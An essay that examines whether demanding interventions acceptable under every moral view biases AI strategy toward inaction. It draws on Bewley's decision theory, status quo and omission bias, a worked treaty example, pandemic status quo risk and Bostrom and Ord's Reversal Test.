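# Does requiring moral robustness bias AI strategy toward inaction?

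## What it means to ask for an AI strategy that every moral view accepts

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies, researchers and donors should do to make the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence go well. Much of it concerns interventions, such as a treaty to slow development or more money for research on keeping AI systems under control. To recommend one, a person needs forecasts of its effects and some idea of what "going well" means. People disagree about what it means, and many doubt their own answer.

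Philosophers call that doubt moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines it as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, rather than about facts that bear on a moral choice. Whether a safety method will work is a factual question, but whether people who do not yet exist matter as much as people who do is a moral one, and no experiment on AI systems would settle it. Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) gives the example of a woman who is torn between two moral views and cannot act on both. A moral view here is a theory or outlook that ranks the available options by their moral merit. On a view centred on justice, she ought to put right the injustices in her community. On a view centred on welfare, she ought to work on reducing existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses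 its prospects.

Slowing AI similarly divides moral views. Suppose a long delay would give researchers time to make superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) much less likely to kill everyone. A view that gives weight to all future generations will tend to favor the delay, because extinction would prevent all later lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls this view the impersonal perspective and notes that under it, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

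Bostrom's own calculations adopt the person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people now alive. Delay could harm them, because about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and superintelligence might bring medicine that would save many of them. He supposes that this medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving people about 1,400 more years of life on average instead of about 40. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately would kill everyone, then launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97%.

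That threshold comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. Bostrom also models waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In that case, the best delay for people now alive is often zero if the initial risk is low, and usually a single-digit number of years if it is higher. So the two perspectives may agree on a short pause but disagree about a long one. In the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that he leaves out other important factors, which would have to be included in judging the best timeline all things considered.

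### The requirement, strict and loose

Faced with conflicts like this, some planners look for interventions that are acceptable under every moral view. Under the strict version of this idea, called the robustness requirement, a decision-maker may pursue an intervention *a* only if it is at least as good as the baseline *b* according to every view in the set under consideration, *V*, and strictly better according to at least one. The baseline is the option against which the decision-maker compares all the others, and it is usually not intervening.

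St Jules (2020) proposes something close to this in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do good most effectively. He favours choosing, where any exist, combinations of interventions that are "better in expectation than doing nothing under all worldviews we find plausible". ("In expectation" means on average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.) His version is a little more demanding than the rule above, because it requires an improvement under every worldview, and his worldviews include beliefs about facts as well as values.

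St Jules's main example is a health programme for people in poverty. The programme helps the people it reaches, but it may also increase meat-eating, and nobody knows what it does to wild animals. On some plausible worldviews it therefore does more harm than good, so his rule excludes it on its own. The rule allows it as part of a package that also pays for enough work for animals to offset the possible harm. He describes the rule as a personal preference, not a requirement of rationality, though he thinks effective altruists often assume it without saying so. He also concedes that it treats doing nothing differently from every other option.

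A strategy can meet looser forms of this requirement without every moral view accepting it. *Maps, Terrain, and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay on the same forum, compares moral views to maps of a landscape, with good outcomes as peaks and terrible ones as valleys. A robust action goes uphill on many plausible maps and avoids the deep valleys on all of them. An intervention can therefore qualify even if it is mildly bad according to one view, but not if it is catastrophic according to any plausible view.

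Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, loosen the idea in another way. They aim to be "somewhat neutral between many different commonly held normative views" by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change the policy each view would otherwise prefer. For example, they ask whether the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence should lead people to give economic equality more or less weight than they do now. This method gives inaction no special standing, so the complaint that robustness favours inaction applies only weakly to it and most strongly to the strict form.

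All of these differ from the dominant method in the philosophical literature, which is to weigh moral views by how probable one thinks they are. In Baker's example, a person can tell a lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. This person gives a one-third probability to Kantian ethics, on which lying is a grave wrong, and two-thirds to classical utilitarianism, on which the lie does slightly more good than the truth. Baker scores the truth at 10 on the Kantian view and 1 on the utilitarian one, and the lie at −100 and 2. The weighted averages are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie, so the person should tell the truth, despite thinking that morality probably favours the lie. The robustness requirement depends only on whether any view on the list ranks the intervention below the baseline, and not on the probabilities or the sizes of the scores.

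This crude rule uses only each view's own ranking of the options, so it avoids two problems with a weighted average. A weighted average requires putting the Kantian's −100 and the utilitarian's 2 on a common scale, and philosophers have no agreed way of doing so. Baker adds that a view with enormous stakes can dominate the average even if its probability is tiny. But under this rule, a small objection from one view stops an intervention just as surely as a large one.

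How much this requirement rules out depends on which moral views are included. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that every view would accept even preventing human extinction. Negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. People already slaughter an estimated 100 billion animals a year, most of them from factory farms, and if humanity survives and settles other planets, it might continue the practice there. If negative utilitarianism is included, AI safety work may therefore fail the strict test of being acceptable to every view. The post does not draw that conclusion. It recommends spreading money and careers across several worldviews according to their plausibility and stakes, and its writer acknowledges in a reply to a reader that not acting has downsides too.

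### Why people want it

Humility is perhaps the most common motive for seeking such a strategy. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill recalls that every generation has had members who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found them obviously wrong. He expects the same of any utopia designed today. So he proposes aiming for an intermediate condition, which he calls viatopia, from which society could steer toward a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He intends the idea to be useful to people with many different moral perspectives. He suggests viatopia might include, among other things, low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. Despite his humility, MacAskill favors action over restraint, and wants people to work toward viatopia during the transition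 to superintelligence.

A second motive, cooperation, would remain even for someone with no doubts about ethics. Google DeepMind (2020) argued in a post about which values AI systems should follow that, however confident we became in one moral theory, other people would still hold different beliefs. The post therefore recommends looking for principles acceptable to people with a wide range of reasonable views. The same reasoning applies to strategy, because a treaty on AI needs signatures from governments with different ethical views, and people will resist a plan they regard as an attack on their values. But this is a reason to seek broad support, which is much less demanding than acceptability under every moral view that somebody finds plausible.

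Another motive for the requirement is the wish to avoid serious wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks it 49% likely that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who can give a human being a very slight benefit by doing those animals massive harm. It seems reckless to go ahead because the odds are 51 to 49 in favour. The Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement of the seventeenth century, went much further and held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The robustness requirement resembles their position, since it lets a single dissenting view forbid an act, however improbable that view is.

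Such a strict standard is hard to live by. As the encyclopedia points out, anyone who drives a friend to the airport takes a small risk of killing a pedestrian, and we do not think the drive impermissible. Some philosophers reject the whole approach and hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, regardless of what she believes. But for planners who cannot tell which principles are true, the 49% case is still persuasive. The person in that case has a harmless alternative, since she can leave the animals alone. Whether AI strategy offers one depends on what happens when nobody intervenes.

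### The baseline in a race

"Doing nothing" can refer to the present state, which is how things are now, or to the default course, which is what will happen if the decision-maker does not intervene. In many everyday choices the two coincide. An employee who ignores the letter about pension plans, for example, keeps the plan she has. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, could therefore define the status quo alternative as doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision. In the health plans and retirement programmes they studied, doing nothing meant keeping the current plan.

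If a government or a foundation stands aside during an AI race, the race goes on and the present state soon disappears. Many of the world's biggest companies are competing to build superintelligence, and Bostrom and colleagues describe how such a contest can be self-reinforcing, as developers who want to be first may spend less on safety research and refuse delays for installing and testing methods of control. Forethought describes the likely result of standing aside as "defaulting to whatever emerges from market and geopolitical dynamics". Keeping the present state would take a very large intervention. Bostrom cites a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms.

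The arithmetic of the robustness requirement can hide how bad the default course might be. St Jules gives doing nothing a score of zero on every worldview because he measures how much difference each intervention makes compared with doing nothing, not how good the world is. The default course could still end in disaster, so a score of zero does not mean that doing nothing is harmless. Worries about the default course are not limited to people who fear AI. Bostrom, whose calculations often favour an early launch, also denies that the choice lies between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", because people keep dying while the technology is delayed.

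Two biases that psychologists have identified may be involved here. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it keeps the status quo. Omission bias is an unjustified preference for inaction over action when acting would have an equal or better outcome. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, mention people who would not stop a patient's life-sustaining treatment, yet would not have started it in an otherwise identical case. Such people have no settled opinion on whether the patient should have the treatment and lean toward whichever choice requires no act. Baron and Ritov call this tendency a bias because it prevents people from achieving their own goals. Someone who believes that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions will dispute the label because they consider the preference justified.

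Status quo bias and omission bias lead people to the same option when keeping things as they are takes no effort, so an observer cannot tell which one is at work. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated them with scenarios in which change happens unless somebody acts. An AI race has that structure. A planner with status quo bias would tend to favor an enforced ban, which keeps the world roughly as it is, while one with omission bias would leave the race alone and accept the upheaval. A rule whose baseline is non-intervention therefore risks building in omission bias and may do little to protect the status quo.

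The objection to requiring moral robustness is that it biases AI strategy toward inaction, because every intervention must be acceptable to all moral views, while leaving the AI race alone is treated as the baseline and never has to pass that test. Yet leaving the race alone will also have large effects, some of which many of the same views would condemn. Defenders can reply that causing harm is worse than allowing it, that harms count for more than benefits of equal size, or that caution and the value of what already exists justify having a default.

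## How a unanimity requirement favours doing nothing

The robustness requirement combines two rules. Under the first, an intervention counts as better than the baseline only when all the moral views agree that it is. Under the second, the planner stays with the baseline when the views disagree. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) gives each rule its own assumption, which makes it possible to see which one produces the bias toward inaction.

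### Bewley's theory

The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. The standard theory of choice has little room for that distinction, because it gives a rational person a definite probability for every event. It also assumes completeness: between any two options, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Bewley dropped completeness. His decision-maker holds a whole set of probability distributions, each a different theory of how likely the possible outcomes are. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, state his rule compactly. She chooses option *f* over the status quo *g* only if

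expected utility of *f* under *p* > expected utility of *g* under *p*, for every distribution *p* in her set.

Suppose a town is considering a flood wall that costs 10 and would prevent damage of 100 if a flood came. The town's engineers put the chance of a flood between 5% and 30%. At 5%, the wall prevents only 5 of expected damage, so building it brings an expected loss of 5. At 30%, building it brings an expected gain of 20. Building is therefore better on some estimates and worse on others, so under a unanimity requirement the town can rank neither option above the other.

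The council still has to choose, and Bewley's inertia assumption settles the choice. It holds that a status quo exists and that a person accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. So the town does not build. But suppose the wall already stood, and the town could recover the 10 by pulling it down. Demolition would gain 5 on the lowest estimate and lose 20 on the highest, so the wall would stay. With the same estimates and values, whether the town ends up with a wall depends on whether it started with one.

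A person can find it reasonable to leave two options unranked and still see no reason to favour the one already in place. *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the journal version of the theory, is mainly about how to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality, and it offers three versions of the assumption. Anyone who adopts the robustness requirement similarly has to specify and defend a preference for the existing option.

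### What unanimity leaves open

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a preference objectively rational if the decision-maker could convince any reasonable person of it, given her own goals. Requiring agreement across all the probability distributions in the model yields objectively rational preferences, but it typically leaves many pairs of options unranked. Gilboa and colleagues don't consider this irrational, because someone who lacks information does better to stay silent than to pretend to know. But the decision-maker will eventually make a decision, so something has to complete the ranking.

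Their legal analogy is to a criminal court, which convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. When the evidence doesn't settle the matter, as often happens, the court completes the ranking by defaulting to "not guilty". The justification for this default is that most people think it much worse to punish the innocent than to release the guilty. Civil courts have no such obvious default and treat the two parties more evenly. The robustness requirement treats a proposed AI treaty like a conviction, but moral disagreement does not settle whether the treaty should be treated that way.

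An incomplete ranking can also be completed without a default. Gilboa and colleagues do this by comparing worst cases, so that a person prefers the option whose lowest expected utility is higher. Without a wall, the town's expected flood damage could be as high as 30, while the wall costs 10 whatever happens, so under this rule the town should build. The town's estimates still disagree as much as before. Only the rule for choosing when they disagree has changed, so the earlier decision not to build came from inertia and not from the demand for agreement.

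A planner who puts off deciding because moral views disagree may still end up doing nothing. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (Gerasimou, 2015) contrasts a consumer who owns insurance policy A and could switch to B or C with a consumer who has no insurance and could buy any of the three. If the owner of A cannot find a better policy, she keeps A. If the uninsured consumer cannot rank any policy above another, in Gerasimou's model she defers her choice and stays uninsured. She does so even though she has not judged being uninsured better than the policies, and might gladly buy any one of them if it were the only one on offer.

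Indecision does the same kind of harm in an AI race. A committee that postpones its decision on a treaty until its members agree lets the race continue, even if its rules contain no inertia assumption and no member thinks the race deserves protection. Deleting a default from the procedure is therefore not enough to remove the bias toward inaction. The committee also needs a way to decide when its members remain divided.

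### From probabilities to moral views

Bewley's evaluations are probability distributions, which represent beliefs about facts. His decision-maker knows what she values but is unsure what will happen. Applying his result to moral views extends the theory, because moral views differ on what is worth wanting.

Much of the structure stays the same when moral views replace probability distributions. The condition must hold for every moral view under consideration instead of every distribution in the decision maker's set, and disagreement still leaves options unranked. But Bewley's theory uses one utility function for all the distributions, so a gain of 20 on one estimate and a loss of 5 on another are measured in the same unit. Moral views have no such shared unit, so their worst cases can't be compared, although the unanimity condition can still be applied.

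*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) comes closer to the moral case because its model uses criteria instead of probabilities. When a person has no status quo, she picks the option with the highest total score across all her criteria. When she has one, she first discards every option that scores below it on any criterion, then picks the option with the highest total from those left. The first step is almost the same as the robustness requirement, with criteria in place of moral views.

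Masatlioglu and Ok derived this procedure from axioms about a person's choices. Under the axiom that expresses status quo bias, a person who would leave *x* for *y* would choose only *y* if *y* were her status quo. They also assumed that her choices are consistent while her status quo stays the same, and that a hopeless status quo makes no difference to her. For example, someone who must choose between job offers in Boston and San Diego, with homelessness as the default, will choose as if there were no default. They proved that, for any finite set of options, a person's choices fit these axioms exactly when the procedure produces those choices for some list of criteria.

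This reverses Bewley's reasoning. He assumed an incomplete ranking and inertia and derived the resulting choices, whereas Masatlioglu and Ok assumed choices biased toward the status quo and derived an incomplete ranking from them. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, had already proved a similar result for probabilities. A person whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if she were "scared" of making the wrong move, and leaves her status quo only for something that does at least as well under every probability distribution she considers, and better under some.

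The criteria in these theorems are whatever numbers reproduce a person's choices. The person may never have thought of them, let alone regard them as moral views. The theorems imply that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell a principled test of unanimity from a plain attachment to the status quo, which is awkward for the requirement's defenders. They do not imply that everyone who asks for robustness is biased, but any difference between the two has to lie in the reasons a planner can give for protecting that particular baseline.

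A similar result appears in AI alignment research on what preferences an advanced AI system could have. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a committee that changes its pizza order only if nobody objects. One member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options can come from some such committee. Its members differ in their values and not in their forecasts, so they resemble moral views more closely than Bewley's distributions do.

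### A treaty and some standards work

Suppose a foundation can support a treaty to slow AI development, work on technical standards for testing AI systems, or do neither. It takes four moral views seriously. The long-run view gives great weight to future generations, and the existing-people view counts only people now alive. The suffering-focused view gives priority to preventing misery, and the constraint view holds that certain acts, such as exposing people to grave danger without their consent, are wrong even when they do some good. The scores below are invented and assume a common scale for all four views, with no intervention at 0.

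| Option | Long-run view | Existing-people view | Suffering-focused view | Constraint view | Passes against no intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It is the baseline |
| Treaty | +60 | −5 | +10 | +20 | No |
| Standards work | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |

The treaty fails because the existing-people view scores it 5 points below the baseline. Standards work does very little good on any view, but it passes. If the foundation added up the scores, the treaty would win by 85 to 4. Ortoleva gives a similar example, in which a person with no status quo would choose the option with the highest expected value. Once she has a status quo, she chooses a less valuable option that beats the status quo on every distribution. If that safer option is unavailable, she keeps the status quo.

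Doing nothing also fails the unanimity test against the treaty, because three of the four views rank it lower. The test leaves the two options unranked, and the foundation chooses doing nothing only because it has decided to reject unranked proposals.

Disagreement about how to rank two options does not make them tied. In the example, the views disagree about how the treaty ranks against both doing nothing and standards work. If disagreement meant a tie, the treaty would be exactly as good as each of them, so standards work would be exactly as good as doing nothing. Yet all four views prefer standards work to doing nothing. When the foundation turns down the treaty, it may therefore be giving up something much better, and the unanimity test does not measure how much better.

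Now suppose the treaty is already in force and someone proposes repealing it. Repeal would return every score to 0. Measured from the treaty, that is a change of −60 on the long-run view, +5 on the existing-people view, −10 on the suffering-focused view and −20 on the constraint view. Three views object, so repeal fails. Replacing the treaty with standards work also fails, because it would improve matters only for people now alive. The foundation can therefore support neither adopting the treaty nor, once it is in force, repealing it, even though its moral views and the facts are the same in both cases. Philosophers have used reversals of this kind to test for status quo bias.

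A defender can rightly answer that the two situations differ. Repealing a treaty breaks promises and upsets plans that depend on it, and signing one has drawbacks of its own. But those differences belong in the scores. If breaking a promise is bad on the constraint view, repeal should score lower on that view. The robustness requirement gives the baseline extra protection beyond whatever the scores include, even when, as here, the change itself has no drawbacks.

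The baseline gets this protection however uncertain its consequences are. People generally tend to dislike unknown odds, but in an experiment that Ortoleva cites, those who already held a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it when they could have swapped it for one with known odds. His model fits this behaviour. Inertia is therefore different from caution about the unknown. An AI race is very unpredictable, but a planner who follows Bewley's rule will still stay with it unless an alternative does better on every probability distribution in her set.

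Echenique and colleagues describe a rule that makes new options even harder to choose. A person leaves the status quo only if the new option does better under the least favourable probability distribution than the status quo does under the most favourable one. They suggest that this might suit a cautious choice between an established medical treatment and a new one. In AI strategy, it would rule out almost any change, because the race brings enormous benefits on the most optimistic forecasts, and a treaty would have to exceed those benefits on the most pessimistic forecast of its effects.

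### Judging proposals one at a time

Some of the bias toward inaction comes from considering each proposal separately. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and a co-author, withdraws Wentworth's earlier claim that a committee with vetoes wastes nothing. Wentworth now thinks such committees are often wasteful.

Their new example has two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both like it better. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John would refuse a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would refuse one from anchovy to pepperoni. So although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, they keep mushroom unless someone offers that exact swap. They would do better to agree in advance that each gives up one veto, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy no more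 often than before and with pepperoni more often in place of mushroom. The argument assumes, among other things, that John and David expect the same offers.

A planner can bargain on behalf of moral views by combining proposals. Suppose the foundation could also pay for faster medical research, which scores 0 on the long-run view, +6 on the existing-people view, 0 on the suffering-focused view and −2 on the constraint view, because of the experiments involved. Like the treaty, this fails the test on its own. If the scores can be added, the two together score +60, +1, +10 and +18, and the package passes. St Jules's advice to choose combinations of interventions works in the same way.

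Packages are probably the best remedy for someone who wants to keep the robustness requirement. In practice, though, whoever proposes the treaty must find and pay for something to offset every objection to it, while nobody has to offset the objections to letting the race continue.

### The effect of adding views

A planner who worries about her own moral blind spots will want to consult more views, but under the robustness requirement this makes it harder for her to act. Suppose each view approves of an intervention with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that four views all approve is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. With ten views it falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. For the intervention to have an even chance of approval by all ten, each view would have to approve with probability of about 0.93.

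Real moral views are not independent. A policy that is good on one view will often be good on similar views, so the true figures would usually be higher than these. If all the views always agreed, the chance would stay at 0.8 however many were added. But however much the views overlap, adding one can never unblock an intervention that another view has already blocked. A new view helps only when every earlier view was exactly neutral and the new one is in favour. Echenique and colleagues similarly observe that the larger a person's set of beliefs, the more options she cannot compare. Masatlioglu and Ok in effect measure status quo bias by the number of alternatives a person finds acceptable. If two people rank options identically when there is no status quo, the one who accepts fewer alternatives to a given status quo is the more biased toward it.

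A planner will still usually have something to do. If she has 20 unrelated proposals, each with a 0.11 chance of passing, the chance that all of them fail is only about one in ten. But the proposals that pass will tend to be the ones that give nobody much to object to, like the standards work, and a large search for acceptable interventions may find many of these.

Leaving the race alone would have the same 0.11 chance of passing if it also had to be acceptable under all ten views, with a probability of 0.8 for each. The robustness requirement exempts it from this test, so its chance of remaining available is 1 however many views the planner consults. Moral humility is supposed to make people less sure of all their options, but here it counts against every option except leaving the race alone.

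A unanimity requirement also gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list of moral outlooks. An opponent can block the treaty by finding one more outlook that counts against it and persuading the planner that this outlook is plausible, without having to show that the treaty would do harm.

### Tolerating small objections

An obvious fix is to ignore trivial complaints. Masatlioglu and Ok model a version of this in which a shopper will accept losing up to a fixed amount of each good she owns. If that amount is zero, she refuses any loss. As it grows, she becomes less biased toward what she has, and in the limit her status quo no longer affects her choice.

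Suppose the foundation will overlook objections of up to 1 point, and suppose the treaty's effects scale evenly with its strength. The full treaty still fails, because it scores −5 on the existing-people view. At one fifth of its strength it scores +12, −1, +2 and +4, and it passes. At a quarter it scores −1.25 on the existing-people view and fails. Under the strict requirement, every weakened version would fail too, because even an objection of a hundredth of a point would rule it out. Tolerating small objections therefore allows the foundation to act, but only minimally.

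The strongest objection alone determines how large the intervention can be, regardless of the benefit. If the full treaty were worth 6,000 points on the long-run view instead of 60, the foundation would still have to stop at one fifth of it.

It is also generous to assume that a policy's benefit scales evenly with its size. A treaty that covered a fifth of the world's AI computing power might achieve far less than a fifth of the benefit, because developers could move their work to the rest. The foundation would then be choosing a treaty because it is weak, and AI development would slow very little. For other policies, the first small step may bring most of the benefit, and a tolerance threshold does little damage in those cases.

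Tolerance also brings back the problem of putting the views on a common scale, which the strict requirement avoided. The planner has to set a threshold for each view by judgment, and a view with a lower threshold than the others has a stronger veto.

The baseline can also shift gradually. Once a treaty at one fifth of full strength is in force, it becomes the new status quo, and adding another fifth again loses only 1 point on the existing-people view. After five rounds the full treaty is in place, with a total loss of 5 points that the foundation would have refused to impose all at once. Masatlioglu and Ok measure the tolerated loss from whatever the shopper holds at the time, which allows this to happen. A planner can prevent it by measuring every proposal against the status quo on a fixed date, but then she has to defend the choice of date.

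### Which interventions survive

The essay *Maps, Terrain, and Moral Uncertainty* advises looking for actions that many moral theories count as improvements. In February 2026 a reader posted a comment on this advice, quoting at length from an answer by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Claude argued that the strategy has a "systematic directional bias" toward interventions that bring measurable benefits soon, to beings who already exist, by well-understood means. In its view, speculative and long-term work does badly under the strategy because the theories that value such work most also differ most from the rest.

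The answer offers no data, so it is only as strong as its argument. The four-view example gives the argument some support, because the treaty's largest benefits are on the long-run view and the existing-people view blocks it. But the argument concerns the loose form of robustness and fits the strict form less well. St Jules's health programme for people in poverty is among the most near-term and measurable kinds of charity, yet it fails his test because it might harm animals. When a single dissenting view can block a project, near-term projects can be blocked too, and the bias is toward small or inoffensive interventions of every kind.

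The quoted answer also proposes a compromise of doing whatever looks good on every plausible theory and weighing the theories against one another when they disagree. That would keep Bewley's unanimity but drop his inertia. The foundation would fund the standards work at once, and the existing-people view's 5 points would count against the treaty without automatically ruling it out.

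## Why leaving the AI race alone is also a choice with large effects

A planner who leaves the AI race alone whenever moral views conflict assumes that waiting is safe. Critics of the robustness requirement doubt this. Their best argument comes from medical ethics, where regulators often have to choose between allowing an untested treatment and leaving an illness untreated.

### When the status quo deserves trust

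In ordinary times, drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until tests have shown that it is safe and works. Chappell (2021), in *Pandemic Ethics and Status Quo Risk*, argues that the best justification for this policy depends on most people being tolerably well without the medicine. Waiting then makes sense because an untested drug might do more harm than good, as thalidomide did. He takes no position on whether this justification succeeds even in ordinary times. He argues only that it gives the status quo no special standing in principle and that it no longer applies when the status quo is dangerous.

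Chappell calls that danger status quo risk, the harm to expect if nobody makes the proposed intervention. In a pandemic, it can be far larger than the risk of intervening. In April 2021, US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine out of "an abundance of caution" because about one recipient in a million had developed dangerous blood clots. Many European countries had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on similar grounds a few weeks earlier. Vaccines were scarce in Europe and Covid was spreading, so he thinks the European suspensions probably increased deaths. If so, he would call them reckless, because caution requires considering the total risk people face, not just the risk from one source. Borrowing a comparison from Govind Persad, he says it isn't prudent to stay on the railway tracks in front of a train because the exit ladder is overdue for a safety check.

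The way officials describe a choice can hide the effects of doing nothing. A British committee advised against vaccinating children under 16, although it accepted that the benefits were marginally greater than the known harms, and noted that the public values safety more than benefits. But the benefit of a vaccine is protection from disease, so, as Chappell points out, both options were about safety. Much of the benefit of an AI treaty would likewise be protection from disaster.

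Chappell's argument needs some care when applied to AI. He argues mostly for lifting restrictions, so that willing people can take an experimental vaccine or let researchers infect them in a trial, and respect for their choices supports this. A treaty to slow AI would impose restrictions. If badly designed, it could also harm people everywhere, whereas blood clots, as he remarks, aren't contagious. But his central point still applies. A planner cannot call leaving the race alone cautious until she has compared the dangers of the race with those of the treaty.

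### How safe the race is

People who disagree sharply about what to do can agree that leaving the AI race alone is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom, who often favours an early launch, warns that systems somewhat short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make new bioweapons, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to trigger a major war. Someone who expects AI to change very little can still regard the race as fairly safe and reasonably prefer not to intervene. But the robustness requirement favours leaving the race alone whatever the planner believes about its dangers.

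The race also appears to be close. In 2026, Bostrom wrote that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and put the leader's advantage at a few months. If the leader stopped, its nearest rival would presumably reach the same level within months, and if another developer stopped, the leader would carry on as before. One developer's abstention would therefore probably delay AI very little, although this is an inference from Bostrom's estimate. Abstention could still have other effects, since the remaining competitors might feel free to take more care, or a less careful company might take the developer's place.

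A frontrunner could still stop, but only for a short time. Bostrom finds it attractive for a developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A developer with a lead of a few months could perhaps stop for some weeks without losing its position, but it would probably lose it by pausing for a year unless its competitors paused too.

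What counts as inaction also depends on who is deciding. For a government, it means letting the companies continue. For a company, it could mean building nothing or carrying on with its existing plans. If the company's baseline is to build nothing, the robustness requirement will probably forbid it to build superintelligence, since doing so will be unacceptable under at least one plausible moral view, but if its baseline is to carry on, the requirement will probably forbid a long pause.

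Even a successful global ban would not keep society as it is. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that society will stand still if technology does. It takes an example from Lewis Anslow, another critic of this assumption. Campaigners against nuclear power unintentionally increased coal use, because economies kept growing and countries burned more coal to make up for having less nuclear power. If nobody built a better AI model, companies would still find new uses for existing ones, which would continue to spread disinformation and automate jobs. Existing AI would therefore still pose a risk under a ban, though probably a much smaller one than an unrestrained race would if the warnings about superintelligence are right.

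### The Reversal Test

Any estimate of the risk of leaving things as they are relies partly on judgment, and experiments suggest that people's judgment tends to favour whatever they already have. Chappell suspected this bias in American vaccination policy. Britain delayed second doses so that more people could have a first dose sooner, while many Americans assumed it was safer to give second doses on schedule. He doubted many of them would have called for earlier second doses if delay had been the original plan.

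In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) turned this kind of suspicion into a general method. Their main example is a medically safe technology for raising human intelligence. Many people think its overall consequences would be bad, so Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most will say no, which commits them to the belief that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. When a quantity can take many values, few of them are local optima, so it would be surprising if the present value happened to be one. People who oppose both changes therefore need to explain why the present level is a local optimum, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

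There are sometimes good reasons to keep things as they are. The average size of the human heart relative to the body is probably close to a local optimum, because natural selection would have removed much worse ratios. The United States may be right to keep its customary units even if the metric system is better, because switching would cost so much. Bostrom and Ord likewise accept that making everyone four inches taller might not be worthwhile, since people have designed clothes, buildings and vehicles for the present range of heights. The possible losses from a change are also sometimes much larger than the possible gains.

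Someone who thinks it would be bad either to slow AI progress down or to speed it up has to explain why the present pace is about right. That pace results from competition among companies and governments, and nobody chose it by weighing its harms and benefits for humanity. A company that takes a risk with everyone's safety bears only a small part of the possible harm. A more promising explanation is the money and effort needed to negotiate and enforce any change. But many people in the debate don't think the present pace is best, so they have nothing to explain. Some want to slow AI down because of the risk of extinction, and others want to speed it up for the sake of medicine.

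### Poisoned water and an AI slowdown

In the Double Reversal Test, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it or find other water, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Bostrom and Ord think that people should obviously take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will slowly become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning, because the therapy is permanent. It would be absurd for them to poison the water again to prevent this. But then they accept the same outcome that the therapy would have produced without the poison, so they have a strong reason to think that using the therapy would have been good even if there had been no poison.

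In the story, "status quo" can mean either the present state or the default course. When the poison arrives, keeping the present state requires an intervention to hold intelligence at its current level. When the poison disappears, following the default course means letting intelligence rise. A person who opposed enhancement only out of attachment to one of these will favor higher intelligence at one stage and oppose it at the other.

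A similar thought experiment applies to an AI slowdown. Suppose a cheap new way of making chips is about to double the pace of AI progress, and governments agree to limits on training that hold it at today's pace. Many people who would oppose a slowdown now might accept those limits. Years later the supply of chips shrinks again and, with the limits still in force, AI progress falls to half of today's pace. Anyone who thinks governments should keep the limits at that point, rather than lift them to restore today's pace, has a reason to support the same limits now, even without a chip breakthrough.

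This argument is weaker than the original. To undo the gene therapy's effect, people would have to damage their own brains, which nobody wants to do. Governments could undo the slowdown by repealing a rule, and someone who wants AI medicine soon can sensibly support repeal. That answer would show that the person's objection to a slowdown does not come from status quo bias. Governments considering whether to lift the limits would also have finished the hard work of negotiating them, whereas a government considering a treaty today still has that work ahead of it. Bostrom and Ord say that their test already accounts for transition costs, and for gene therapy it probably does, but a treaty's largest transition costs may come at the start.

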